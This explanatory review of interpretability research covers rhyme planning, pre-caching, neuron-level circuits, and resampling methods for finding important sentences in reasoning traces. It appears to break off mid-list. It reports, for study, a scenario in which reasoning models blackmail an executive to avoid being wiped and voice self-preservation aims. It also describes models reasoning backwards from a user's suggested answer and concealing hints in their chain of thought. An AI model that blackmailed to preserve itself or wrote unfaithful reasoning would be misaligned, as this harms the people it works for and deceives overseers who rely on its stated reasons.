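Among known circuits, this one is perhaps the strongest example of an effect that spans several tokens. An iteration head also connects many steps, but it relies on the model writing each state into the text. In the couplet, information at one position affects several later words while it is still absent from the text. The test is also demanding, because the researchers intervened before the second line existed and then let the model write freely, so any effect had to last through the model's own choice of words.

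Several parts of the process are still unclear. The graph shows what activated the candidate words, but "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time, so the choice between them may have depended partly on the words the model wrote next. The plan stays in the key-value cache whichever tokens are sampled, but an unlikely word early in the line might fit "habit" better than "rabbit", and the model would then have to change its ending or write an awkward line. Lindsey and colleagues changed the plan and measured how the words changed. Forcing an unexpected word into the line without changing the plan would show how firmly the model keeps to it. The plan also covered only a single line of verse.

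Attribution graphs are also hard to apply to long texts because each one traces back from a single target token. Lindsey and colleagues needed separate graphs for "rabbit" and "like", and graphs for every token on a page would be a huge amount of material to interpret. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, from mental arithmetic to written reasoning that does not match the underlying computation, are among these successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

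Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show that information moved from the line break to the end of the second line, but not why attention heads attended to the line break at that point. This gap is especially important for planning. In another example from the paper, where the model gives the opposite of "small", a crucial step seemed to work by changing where heads attended, and the graph did not show it.

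### Rhymes in open models

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment. They have tested open models instead, with mixed results that depend partly on what counts as planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning). Reading a future word from the model's internal vectors is not enough, because future tokens can be very predictable without the model needing a plan, as when it writes 0, 2, 4, 6.

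One simple test of planning one word ahead uses the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the next word will be "accountant". Among five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this consistently. It had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Removing such features made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many mistakes in the models with 4 billion parameters or more. Both changes had little effect when the right article was "a", which the models preferred by default.

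In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no sign that the model had planned the rhyme. Features that promoted "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write the word.

The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which has index 1 in Python. Suppressing features for "1" made the model close the bracket early instead of writing a comma and the rest of the sorting rule. In another, the supposed plan for a "2" in a formula began in the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. The model has done so little computation by then that the feature may have affected the program in some other way. Nainani and colleagues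 conclude that the model switches between planning and improvisation, even from one token to the next.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a much more general conclusion. They collected first lines for ten groups of rhyming words and averaged each model's internal vectors for each group. Adding a multiple of the difference between two groups' averages at a single token could switch the model from one rhyme to the other. This worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but at the line break the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

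A successful intervention at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so changing its vector is much like changing the word itself. A model that chose a rhyme only at the end of the second line would respond in the same way.

Maar and colleagues therefore tested the words leading up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to complete what was left. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had already made it more likely. Pushing Gemma 2 9B towards a different rhyme also changed the words before it. "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present even in models with a billion parameters.

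Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets by Qwen3. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line caused the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line gave the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of couplets for the larger models, and also changed the words leading up to it. But the changed words did not help the model reach the new rhyme. With the new rhyme features in place, the model was about as likely to produce that rhyme after the words it had written for the old one. This also suggests that the model can rhyme after quite unsuitable wording, as might be needed if sampling produced an unlikely word earlier in the line.

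The two studies tested some of the same models, but their tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so even slight preparation in the second line could affect the result. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model strongly towards a rhyme, which could mask slight preparation. They still found some in their largest model. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active early enough to help produce "in the night". A reasonable reading is that many open models prepare for a rhyme a few words ahead, but few shape a whole line around it.

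### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use information at the line break. They first trained probes to predict the final word of the second line from a model's internal vectors. In the larger models of three families, the probes predicted this word well at the line break, about eight tokens before it appeared. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. The models therefore had information about the ending that they do not usually have so far in advance.

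Then they patched in vectors from a first line that ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with that word. The table gives results for patching every layer at one position.

| Model | Patching the last word of line 1 | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
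| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The probes had shown that the other models held information about the rhyme there, but changing that information made almost no difference, and the models continued to use the rhyme word itself. A successful probe therefore does not establish that a model has a plan.

In Gemma-3-27B, the information moved from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. Patching the rhyme word worked well in earlier layers, then quickly stopped working as patching the line break began to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, but patching all five together had about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire vector at the line break in the best single layer. The percentages are rough because the experiment used only five pairs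 of prompts, with 20 samples for each, but the small sample can't explain a contrast as large as 67 per cent against almost zero.

Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme at the line break, but Ma and Rui tested which sound the line ended with, not whether the model had chosen a particular word. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between the models, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma. Nobody has yet explained what in Gemma's design or training causes it.

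### Preparing for later tokens

Training a model to predict the next token can also teach it to store information for later ones, because attention connects the positions. If the prediction at token 50 depends on vectors computed at token 40, an error in that prediction can change how the network computes those vectors. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two possible results. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useless for the current prediction because it will help with a later one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps the current prediction, and this happens to be useful at later positions too.

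Wu and colleagues used myopic training to separate these. It prevents errors at later tokens from influencing the computation at earlier ones. Later positions can still read earlier vectors, but training no longer shapes those vectors to help later predictions. The loss in performance shows how much pre-caching matters.

In an artificial task, a model had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous inputs x. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine at each position in its first layer and add them up in its second. Myopic training, which removes the incentive for pre-caching, doesn't reward computing a sine before it is needed, so the model must compute all ten at once. The myopic model's error was 1.26, no better than always answering zero, compared with 0.0074 for the ordinary model. On real text, however, myopic training only slightly hurt the performance of small models like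 GPT-2. The effect grew with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia-2.8B.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that even in tiny models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which roughly halves the probability of a typical correct token. The myopically trained models still represented grammar about as well as those trained normally, so pre-caching must have helped with something else.

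Copying probably involves pre-caching, where a model computes information at one position for use at later ones. An induction head relies on earlier positions storing the token before them, which often does not help with the prediction made there. Rofin and colleagues found that myopic models could not learn a task that requires a similar two-step circuit. Pre-caching can therefore be as simple as storing the previous token, so evidence for it is not evidence that a model plans its sentences.

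They also tested whether pre-caching explains why probes can predict future tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, they removed one feature at a time at position i and measured the KL divergence d between the predictions with and without it:

Q = (sum of d for all later tokens) / (d for the next token)

Features with a high Q, which mainly affect later predictions, were less useful than the others for predicting tokens further ahead. If pre-caching explained the success of probes, they should have been the most useful. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, since most features that help predict later tokens also help predict the next one.

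*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an underlying tension in which the same vector has to both predict the next token and store information that later positions will need. A rhyme plan may do both. The "rabbit" features at the line break help produce the word at the end of the line, but if the plan affects the whole line, they could also help determine its first word. The interventions on Claude show that the features affect later words, however training produced them.

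### Features or neurons

Attribution graphs depend on the transcoder and on people's labels for its features, but recent work suggests that neither may be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of learned features. A graph of neurons needs no transcoder, so it has no reconstruction errors to correct.

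The same group then automated the labelling in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *ADAG* profiles each neuron in a graph by recording which input tokens activated it and which output tokens it promoted or suppressed. It groups neurons with similar profiles and uses a language model to describe each group. A second model predicts the profile from the description, and the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles gives a score.

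The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the model has to identify Texas and then Austin. The automatic descriptions of what activated each group of neurons scored 0.77 on average, against 0.78 for human labels. The automatic descriptions of the groups' effects on the output scored 0.81, against 0.65 for human labels. The human label was clearly better at describing what activated the group that promotes "Austin". A person still has to choose the number of groups. The system also found groups of neurons responsible for harmful medical advice, which the researchers could use to steer the model.

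In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a broader case for analysing neurons. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, so its performance depends mostly on a small share of strong activations. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy which passages would activate it, though this test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random passages. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.

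In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further, arguing that the field misread the original evidence against neurons. The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept across several neurons. In a well-known example from *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper on image recognition that Cammarata co-wrote, a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata now attributes this to ordinary generalisation. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90 per cent of its neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how broadly one defines a job and how many weak activations one includes.

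If neurons turn out to be good enough, attribution graphs will be easier to make and closer to the model's real computation. Using neurons would not by itself extend the graphs to longer texts, because ADAG still treats attention patterns as fixed and traces back from a single output position.

### A line rather than a word

The graphs for "rabbit" and "like" explain why each token was likely, given the text before it. Because the program always took the most probable token, they also partly explain why the model wrote that particular line, though nobody has traced every word in it. The 500 lines rewritten under each intervention help explain the distribution of rollouts, since they show how features at the line break change the endings the model tends to write. Most circuit studies don't attempt this much, but the method depends on the couplet's fixed form. The researchers knew roughly where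 the line would end and what kind of word would end it, so they could look for a plan and count how often it succeeded.

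## Which sentences of a long reasoning trace change the answer

Explaining one line of verse took several attribution graphs, each for a single word. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a mathematics problem, and nobody knows in advance which of them matter. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Anchors* that methods built around a single forward pass are too fine-grained for models that take their own output as input. They suggest explaining reasoning sentence by sentence, because a sentence often corresponds to one step, while a token means little by itself and a paragraph may mix several steps.

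A circuit shows which components made the next token likely. To measure the effect of a sentence, the researchers ask how the final answers would change if the model had written something else at that point. They can find out by having the model continue many times from the same place, which doesn't require looking inside the network.

### Measuring what one sentence changes

An earlier approach was to interrupt the model and force it to answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times after each sentence and found that calculations changed the answers most. But a model interrupted just after picking the right method will still answer incorrectly because it has not yet carried the method out, so the whole improvement is attributed to the later calculation.

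Their main measure, counterfactual importance, lets the model finish its reasoning. For a sentence S, it has three steps:

1. Generate 100 rollouts from the point just before S and 100 from the point just after it.
2. From the first group, keep only the rollouts whose replacement for S has a different meaning.
3. Compare the final answers of those rollouts with the final answers of the second group, using the KL divergence:

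importance of S = KL(answers after a different sentence, answers after S)

An invented example shows why the second step matters. Suppose there is only one possible wrong answer, and 80 per cent of the rollouts that start after S are right. Of the 100 that start before S, 60 begin with a paraphrase of S, and 80 per cent of those are right. The other 40 begin differently, and 30 per cent of those are right. With the filter, which keeps only those 40, the importance of S is 0.58. Without it, the importance would be 0.10, because 60 per cent of all 100 are right.

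The result depends on how the researchers compare meanings. They used an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector, and counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below 0.8. This was the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different regardless of their content. An embedding model might also rate "the answer is 20" and "the answer is 19" as nearly identical. And if the language model almost always writes a similar sentence at some point in the trace, fewer than ten rollouts may remain after those with similar replacements are removed, which makes the estimate noisy.

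Bogdan and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten difficult mathematics questions that the model answered correctly between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. A language model then sorted the sentences by function.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty had more counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. Expressions of uncertainty include backtracking, where the model reconsiders an earlier step. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences, while planning and uncertainty each made up about 15 per cent. The pattern was similar in a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same questions.

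A calculation can be necessary and still have low counterfactual importance. Once the model has chosen a method, it usually carries out the same arithmetic in every rollout, so resampling one line of it changes little. Counterfactual importance is high where rollouts diverge, so calculations might well score highest on problems where the method is obvious but the arithmetic is hard.

The same rollouts can also show how one sentence affects a later one. In one problem, the task is to find how many more 4s than 8s are needed to print the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model counted 187 4s and 98 8s, a difference of 89, and then wrote that this seemed large. That sentence raised the probability of a later sentence about going through each step again by 0.32. Near the end, a sentence about rechecking the 4s in the hundreds place raised the probability of the model's final answer by 0.41.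 The answer was still wrong because the model had missed a 4 in the units place, and the correct count is 188.

### From 20 bits to 19

The most detailed example asks how many binary digits, or bits, it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the zero at the front does not count, so the answer is 19. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached it as follows, with the sentences numbered from 0:

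| Sentences | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 2 to 11 | Five digits of four bits each make 20 bits |
| 12 | It should check this, in case a leading zero affects the count |
| 13 and 14 | It could convert the number to decimal first |
| 15 to 33 | The number is 419,430 in decimal |
| 34 to 41 | This lies between 2^18 and 2^19, so it needs 19 bits |
| 42 to 45 | The two answers conflict |
| 46 to 63 | Both calculations give the same results again |
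| 64 to 66 | Perhaps the first answer was wrong because leading zeros do not count |

Sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value", had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The share of rollouts that ended correctly fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply after sentence 13. Sentence 12 already contains the right idea about the leading zero, but that idea was not enough to produce the right answer. The plan in sentence 13 to use decimal worked because the resulting calculation doesn't involve the leading zero.

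Bogdan and colleagues list five other sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two of them, one proposing to convert the number to decimal and the other to convert it step by step, led to the right answer. A rollout that began by writing the first digit as 0110 got the answer wrong, even though 0110 includes the crucial zero. Forcing the model to answer immediately does not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because the only result the model has at that point is 20.

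### Looking for the attention heads involved

Resampling shows that sentence 13 matters but not how the network uses it. Information from it can reach later tokens only through attention, so Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much each sentence received from those at least four sentences later. Most heads spread this attention widely, but some focused it on particular sentences, and the researchers call these receiver heads.

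Receiver heads were fairly consistent across problems. When the researchers split the problems into two halves, the heads' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.67. The heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, mostly those that set out a plan, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work. In the 66666 trace, the sentences they attended to divide the text into stages, such as the conversion to decimal and the check that follows.

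The evidence that the model depends on these heads is weaker. On 32 problems, it normally scored 64 per cent. Removing 128 of its 1,920 heads made no clear difference, whether they were receiver heads or not. Removing 512 receiver heads cut the score to 28 per cent, but removing 512 other heads, matched by layer as far as possible, cut it to 37 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from the number of heads removed, and only about nine points came from removing receiver heads in particular. Wang and colleagues assigned functions to 26 individual heads in the indirect-object circuit, whereas here the researchers have a large group of heads with a similar attention pattern and do not know what information most of them carry.

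A second method, attention suppression, tests links between sentences directly. The researchers keep the text fixed, block attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and measure the KL divergence at each later token. This captures only the sentence's direct effect, since the sentences it led to are still in the text. In the 66666 trace, sentence 12, about the leading zero, did not improve the answer, but blocking it strongly affected sentence 43, where the model states the conflicting answer, and sentence 66, where it explains the conflict.

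The three methods agree only modestly. A sentence's receiver-head score had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the resampling data. Attention suppression correlated with resampling at 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these figures substantial, because the methods measure different things and resampling is noisy. The correlations were positive in nearly all the traces, so they are probably real, but they are too low for attention patterns to replace resampling. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and a sentence's position in the trace affects its receiver-head score.

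Bogdan and colleagues describe the pattern of wrong answer, conflict and resolution as a tentative chain-of-thought circuit. Its parts are sentences rather than components of the network, and nobody has tested whether it is faithful or complete, as researchers do for ordinary circuits.

### What happens before "Wait"

Backtracking is the step in these traces whose internal causes researchers understand best, partly because it usually begins with a recognisable word such as "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning traces. They averaged the internal vectors shortly before backtracking and subtracted the average over the traces as a whole:

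backtracking direction = mean vector before backtracking − mean vector overall

Steering the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its residual stream during generation made it write "Wait" and "Hmm" much more often. The direction worked best when it was taken from layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, typically around the start of the previous sentence. It does not directly raise the logit of "Wait", so it must act through later layers or later tokens.

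Ward and colleagues also computed the direction from the original Llama model by running it on the same traces. This direction steered the reasoning model about as well as the first, but neither made the original model backtrack. Training on reasoning therefore seems to have linked an existing direction to a new behaviour. It is unclear what the direction represents, because it is active through much of the text, including where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. The researchers conclude that they have found one component of the mechanism and that the rest is unknown.

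Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) searched the same model for features that change the probability of "wait" as the next token, in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. They trained a crosscoder, a network that describes the internal states of two models with one shared set of features, and estimated the effect of each of its 32,768 features. Many of those with the largest effects suppressed the word. Steering with individual features from this group made the model go back to the beginning, express uncertainty or conclude its answer, while strengthening features that promote "wait" often produced only "wait wait wait". The researchers suspect that some of the promoting features just make the model write the word.

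More recently, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) connected backtracking with confidence in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They examined the points where a model has stated an answer and could stop, using over 9,000 rollouts from three 32-billion-parameter models. About 87 per cent of the rollouts contained only one distinct answer, yet the models stated that answer between 4.7 and 8.6 times on average. A backtracking word followed at least half of the statements after which the model kept reasoning, but only about 2 per cent of the final statements.

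At each such point, Cheng and colleagues had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average internal vector for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a confidence direction. In Qwen3-32B, adding this direction just after a stated answer reduced the probability of a backtracking word by 22 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 42 points. A direction built from the difference between final and earlier answers affected backtracking about as much but hardly changed the confidence ratings. The confidence direction changed both backtracking and the ratings, which suggests that it is closer to a common cause of the two.

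The researchers also let the steered models continue writing. Averaged over the three models, more confidence led to 4.2 fewer statements of the answer and about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy, while less confidence led to 4.8 more statements and about 2,500 more tokens. These results are good evidence about the distribution of rollouts because they come from complete continuations. Without steering, however, the ratings correlated only weakly with whether the model stopped, so confidence is probably one influence among several.

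"Wait" can also mark different events. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer through a trace and finds that it often rises suddenly. "Wait" tends to introduce a new line of thought before this rise and a double-check after it. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), based on 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, distinguishes the occasional backtracking of healthy reasoning from backtracking that recurs in bursts late in a trace. If these events have different causes, a single direction for all of them will average over several mechanisms, as the indirect-object circuit may do.

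### Reasons for blackmail

A reasoning model's stated reason for a harmful action may not have influenced the action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined this with a scenario in which an AI system handling a company's email reads that the company will wipe it at five o'clock, that only an executive called Kyle can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, including DeepSeek-R1, and resampled each trace 100 times at every sentence.

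Ordinary counterfactual importance was about equal for every type of sentence. One likely reason is that a model often repeats an idea soon after someone removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore measured a sentence's resilience:

1. Resample from the sentence and look through the new text for the closest match in meaning.
2. If the match is close enough, resample again from that point.
3. Count the rounds until no close match appears.

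They then recalculated importance using only those rollouts in which the idea never came back.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was between 0.001 and 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 50 per cent. Inserting such statements also had almost no effect. Sentences that planned the blackmail were the most important. Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes.

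The result for plans is less informative than it looks, because it comes only from rollouts in which no sentence resembling a plan to threaten Kyle appears again. The model is unlikely to threaten him in those rollouts, so selecting them almost guarantees a large effect. The same selection should, if anything, have exaggerated the importance of self-preservation, which makes its near-zero score more convincing.

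But the score applies to sentences, and the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, so a model could respond to the threat of deletion without ever writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues accept that their black-box measures might miss an internal motive. They would find it somewhat surprising if the motive left no sign in the important sentences, because reasoning this complicated often has to be written out when a single forward pass cannot do it all. A fairer test might remove the wipe from the emails and resample.

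### Why handwritten edits mislead

Before resampling became common, researchers usually tested a chain of thought by editing it by hand. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as ones expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from a different trace by the same model. To get the rest, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

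The first three kinds had little effect on how often the model blackmailed. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. Immediately after the insertion, the model continued as if the sentence were not there in 24.5 per cent of cases with handwritten sentences and 11.4 per cent with resampled ones.

A transformer computes the same thing from the same text, whoever wrote it, so the difference between handwritten and resampled sentences must lie in their words. One handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", followed a sentence reporting that only Kyle could start the wipe, and the model went on discussing his keycard. A resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", identified what was wrong with the far-fetched plan before it, which was to steal Kyle's passcode, and the model dropped the idea. Sentences that an AI agent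 composed using the model's own token probabilities also worked less well than resampled ones, so high probability alone does not seem to be enough.

So if a handwritten edit doesn't change the answer, that is only weak evidence that the reasoning has no effect on it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models also often recovered from errors that researchers had inserted into their reasoning and reached the right answer. Resampling, however, can test only sentences that the model sometimes writes. Its advantage over handwritten edits may also be smaller outside decisions like these. On mathematics problems, models ignored 32 per cent of the resampled sentences but only 9 per cent of the handwritten ones.

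### Pooling many traces

Resampling one trace many times shows where that trace could have gone differently, but another trace for the same problem may have different turning points. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé but continued only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences across traces and averaged the change in the probability of a "yes" for each group.

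Stating in the trace that the question was only whether to interview someone raised the probability of a favourable answer by up to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, mentioning that the applicant was bilingual lowered that probability by 5.9 points. Simple correlation would have given very different results. Traces that contain "Therefore, the answer is no" end in a refusal 99 per cent of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier text has already determined the answer. The researchers also used resampling to study hints that sway an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

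Researchers can also merge the traces themselves into a graph. In an exploratory project, researchers generated 1,000 traces for one prompt, split them into short steps and grouped steps with the same meaning, so that each trace became a path from group to group. The graphs were 35 times smaller than the original text. To test how much information they kept, the researchers cut traces off at random points, generated 150 continuations from each and used the graph to predict how many would be correct. The predictions were about as good as those of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, after it read 20 of the traces. Neither did much better than guessing 50 per cent every time.

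A coarser version of the graph records only which strategy the model is using. On the 66666 problem, the model either converted the number to decimal or counted four bits per digit and then dropped the leading zero. Many rollouts switched between these strategies several times. The conflict between 20 and 19 in the earlier trace therefore seems to be an example of a common pattern in which the model checks one method against the other.

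### Cheaper ways to find important steps

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Generating 100 rollouts at each of the 144 sentences in an average trace from *Thought Anchors* requires 14,400 rollouts. If each rollout is about half as long as the trace, that is about 30 million tokens to analyse a text of 4,200 tokens. Bogdan and colleagues reduce this total by stopping once the answer is settled.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid generating any new text. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence at a time from the question or the trace and runs the model over what is left. It then fits a linear model for every later sentence t:

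average log probability of the tokens in t = constant + sum of β(s, t) over all earlier sentences s still present

In the basic version, β(s, t) is how much the average log probability of sentence t falls when an earlier sentence s is deleted. One forward pass per deleted sentence measures its effect on all later sentences, so a trace of 144 sentences takes about 150 passes instead of 14,400 rollouts.

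Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT with four reasoning models on five sets of problems. They deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much less likely the later text became. AttriCoT beat the attention-suppression method of *Thought Anchors* in 19 of 20 comparisons. On school mathematics with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it scored 217 against 182. The test favours AttriCoT because it relies on the same deletions and log probabilities that AttriCoT uses. The results show that AttriCoT predicts well how deleting sentences changes the probability of the existing text, which may differ from how the deletions would change what the model writes.

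In the 66666 trace, deleting sentence 13 leaves the decimal calculation in place, so the model can still read off 19 bits and AttriCoT would probably give the sentence little credit for the answer. Resampling gives it more credit than any other sentence, because without it the model often never does the calculation. Both results would be correct, because deletion measures how much the model relies on a sentence when the rest of the text is fixed, while resampling measures how the sentence affects what the model writes next.

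*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* tries to predict the results of resampling from the network's internal vectors. Simple probes could identify important sentences fairly reliably, using a tiny fraction of the compute that resampling needs. The paper takes this as a sign that importance is a real property of the model's computation. That may be right, but planning sentences tend to be important, so a probe might learn to recognise the type of sentence and predict importance from that. In *Thought Anchors*, a simple classifier could tell sentence types apart quite well from the last layer.

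### A cause without a mechanism

Attention suppression and AttriCoT extend the first question, why a token was likely given the text so far, to whole sentences. Counterfactual importance addresses the other two questions. It measures how rollouts are distributed after a given beginning, and so locates the points where a particular rollout turned toward its final answer. The 66666 trace reached the correct answer largely because the model happened to propose decimal conversion at sentence 13, when other likely sentences would have led to the incorrect answer of 20 bits.

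Resampling doesn't explain why the model was likely to propose decimal conversion, or how the network turned the proposal into a formula six sentences later. A circuit might explain both, and researchers can use resampling to choose which of the 4,200 tokens to examine first. For backtracking, researchers have begun to connect behaviour in the trace to the model's internals. Steering along an internal direction changes how often a model reconsiders its answer and how long its traces become, but researchers haven't yet identified the components that compute the direction or those that turn it into "Wait".

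## A hint that sways the answer without being mentioned

Resampling measures the effect of sentences that a model wrote, but an answer can also depend on something the model never mentions. Researchers usually study this by putting a hint in the question and checking whether the model mentions using it, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 in 2025. If the hint changes the answer but the written reasoning leaves it out, researchers usually call the chain of thought unfaithful.

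There are two main explanations of how a hint sways a model's answer without being mentioned. One, based on evidence from circuits, is that the model takes the answer from the hint and works backwards to produce steps that lead to it. The other, based on evidence from whole rollouts, is that the hint slightly biases many steps of otherwise genuine reasoning.

### Working backwards from 4

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three short calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

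| Problem | What the model writes | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | The correct root, 0.8 | Features that calculate the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423) | A number, supposedly from a calculator | No sign of a real calculation |
| cos(23423), where the user suggests a final answer of 4 | 0.8 | Features that divide 4 by 5 |

The model had no calculator and could not work out the cosine directly. In the second case it seems to have made up a number, although the graph may be incomplete. For example, the model's guess might be based on the fact that the cosine of a random number is often close to 1 or −1.

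In the third case, the model had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The graph for the digit "8" in "0.8" shows how the model used this suggestion:

1. Features for "4" become active because of the user's answer, and features for "5" because of the multiplication still to come.
2. The "5" features activate features for dividing by 5.
3. These combine with the "4" features to activate features for 4 / 5 = 0.8.
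4. Those features activate others that promote the token "8".

The true cosine is about 0.755, which would give a product of 3.8. Writing 0.8 makes the product exactly 4.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn, which weakened the groups that came after it. Suppressing the last two groups made an answer beginning with "8" less likely, and suppressing the earlier ones moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the reasoning in the cosine problem consistently ended at whatever number the user had suggested, while in the square-root problem the model always got 8 for the root of 64, despite some second-guessing. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the graphs predicted how complete responses would change.

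The example is artificial, though, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find. The graph also can't show why the model used the suggestion instead of making up a number as before, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed.

Lindsey and colleagues call the third case motivated reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), a study of how reinforcement learning can bias a model's reasoning, treats motivated reasoning and unfaithfulness as separate problems. Reasoning is motivated if it is biased towards a conclusion chosen in advance, and unfaithful if it does not reflect the computation behind the answer. The cosine calculation is both, since the model aimed for 4 and did not write down the division. But biased reasoning can still be what led the model to its answer.

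### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues found evidence of this second kind of bias in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They used questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" that always favoured a wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and did the following for every sentence:

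1. Cut off the trace after that sentence.
2. Place the remaining text after the same question, without the hint.
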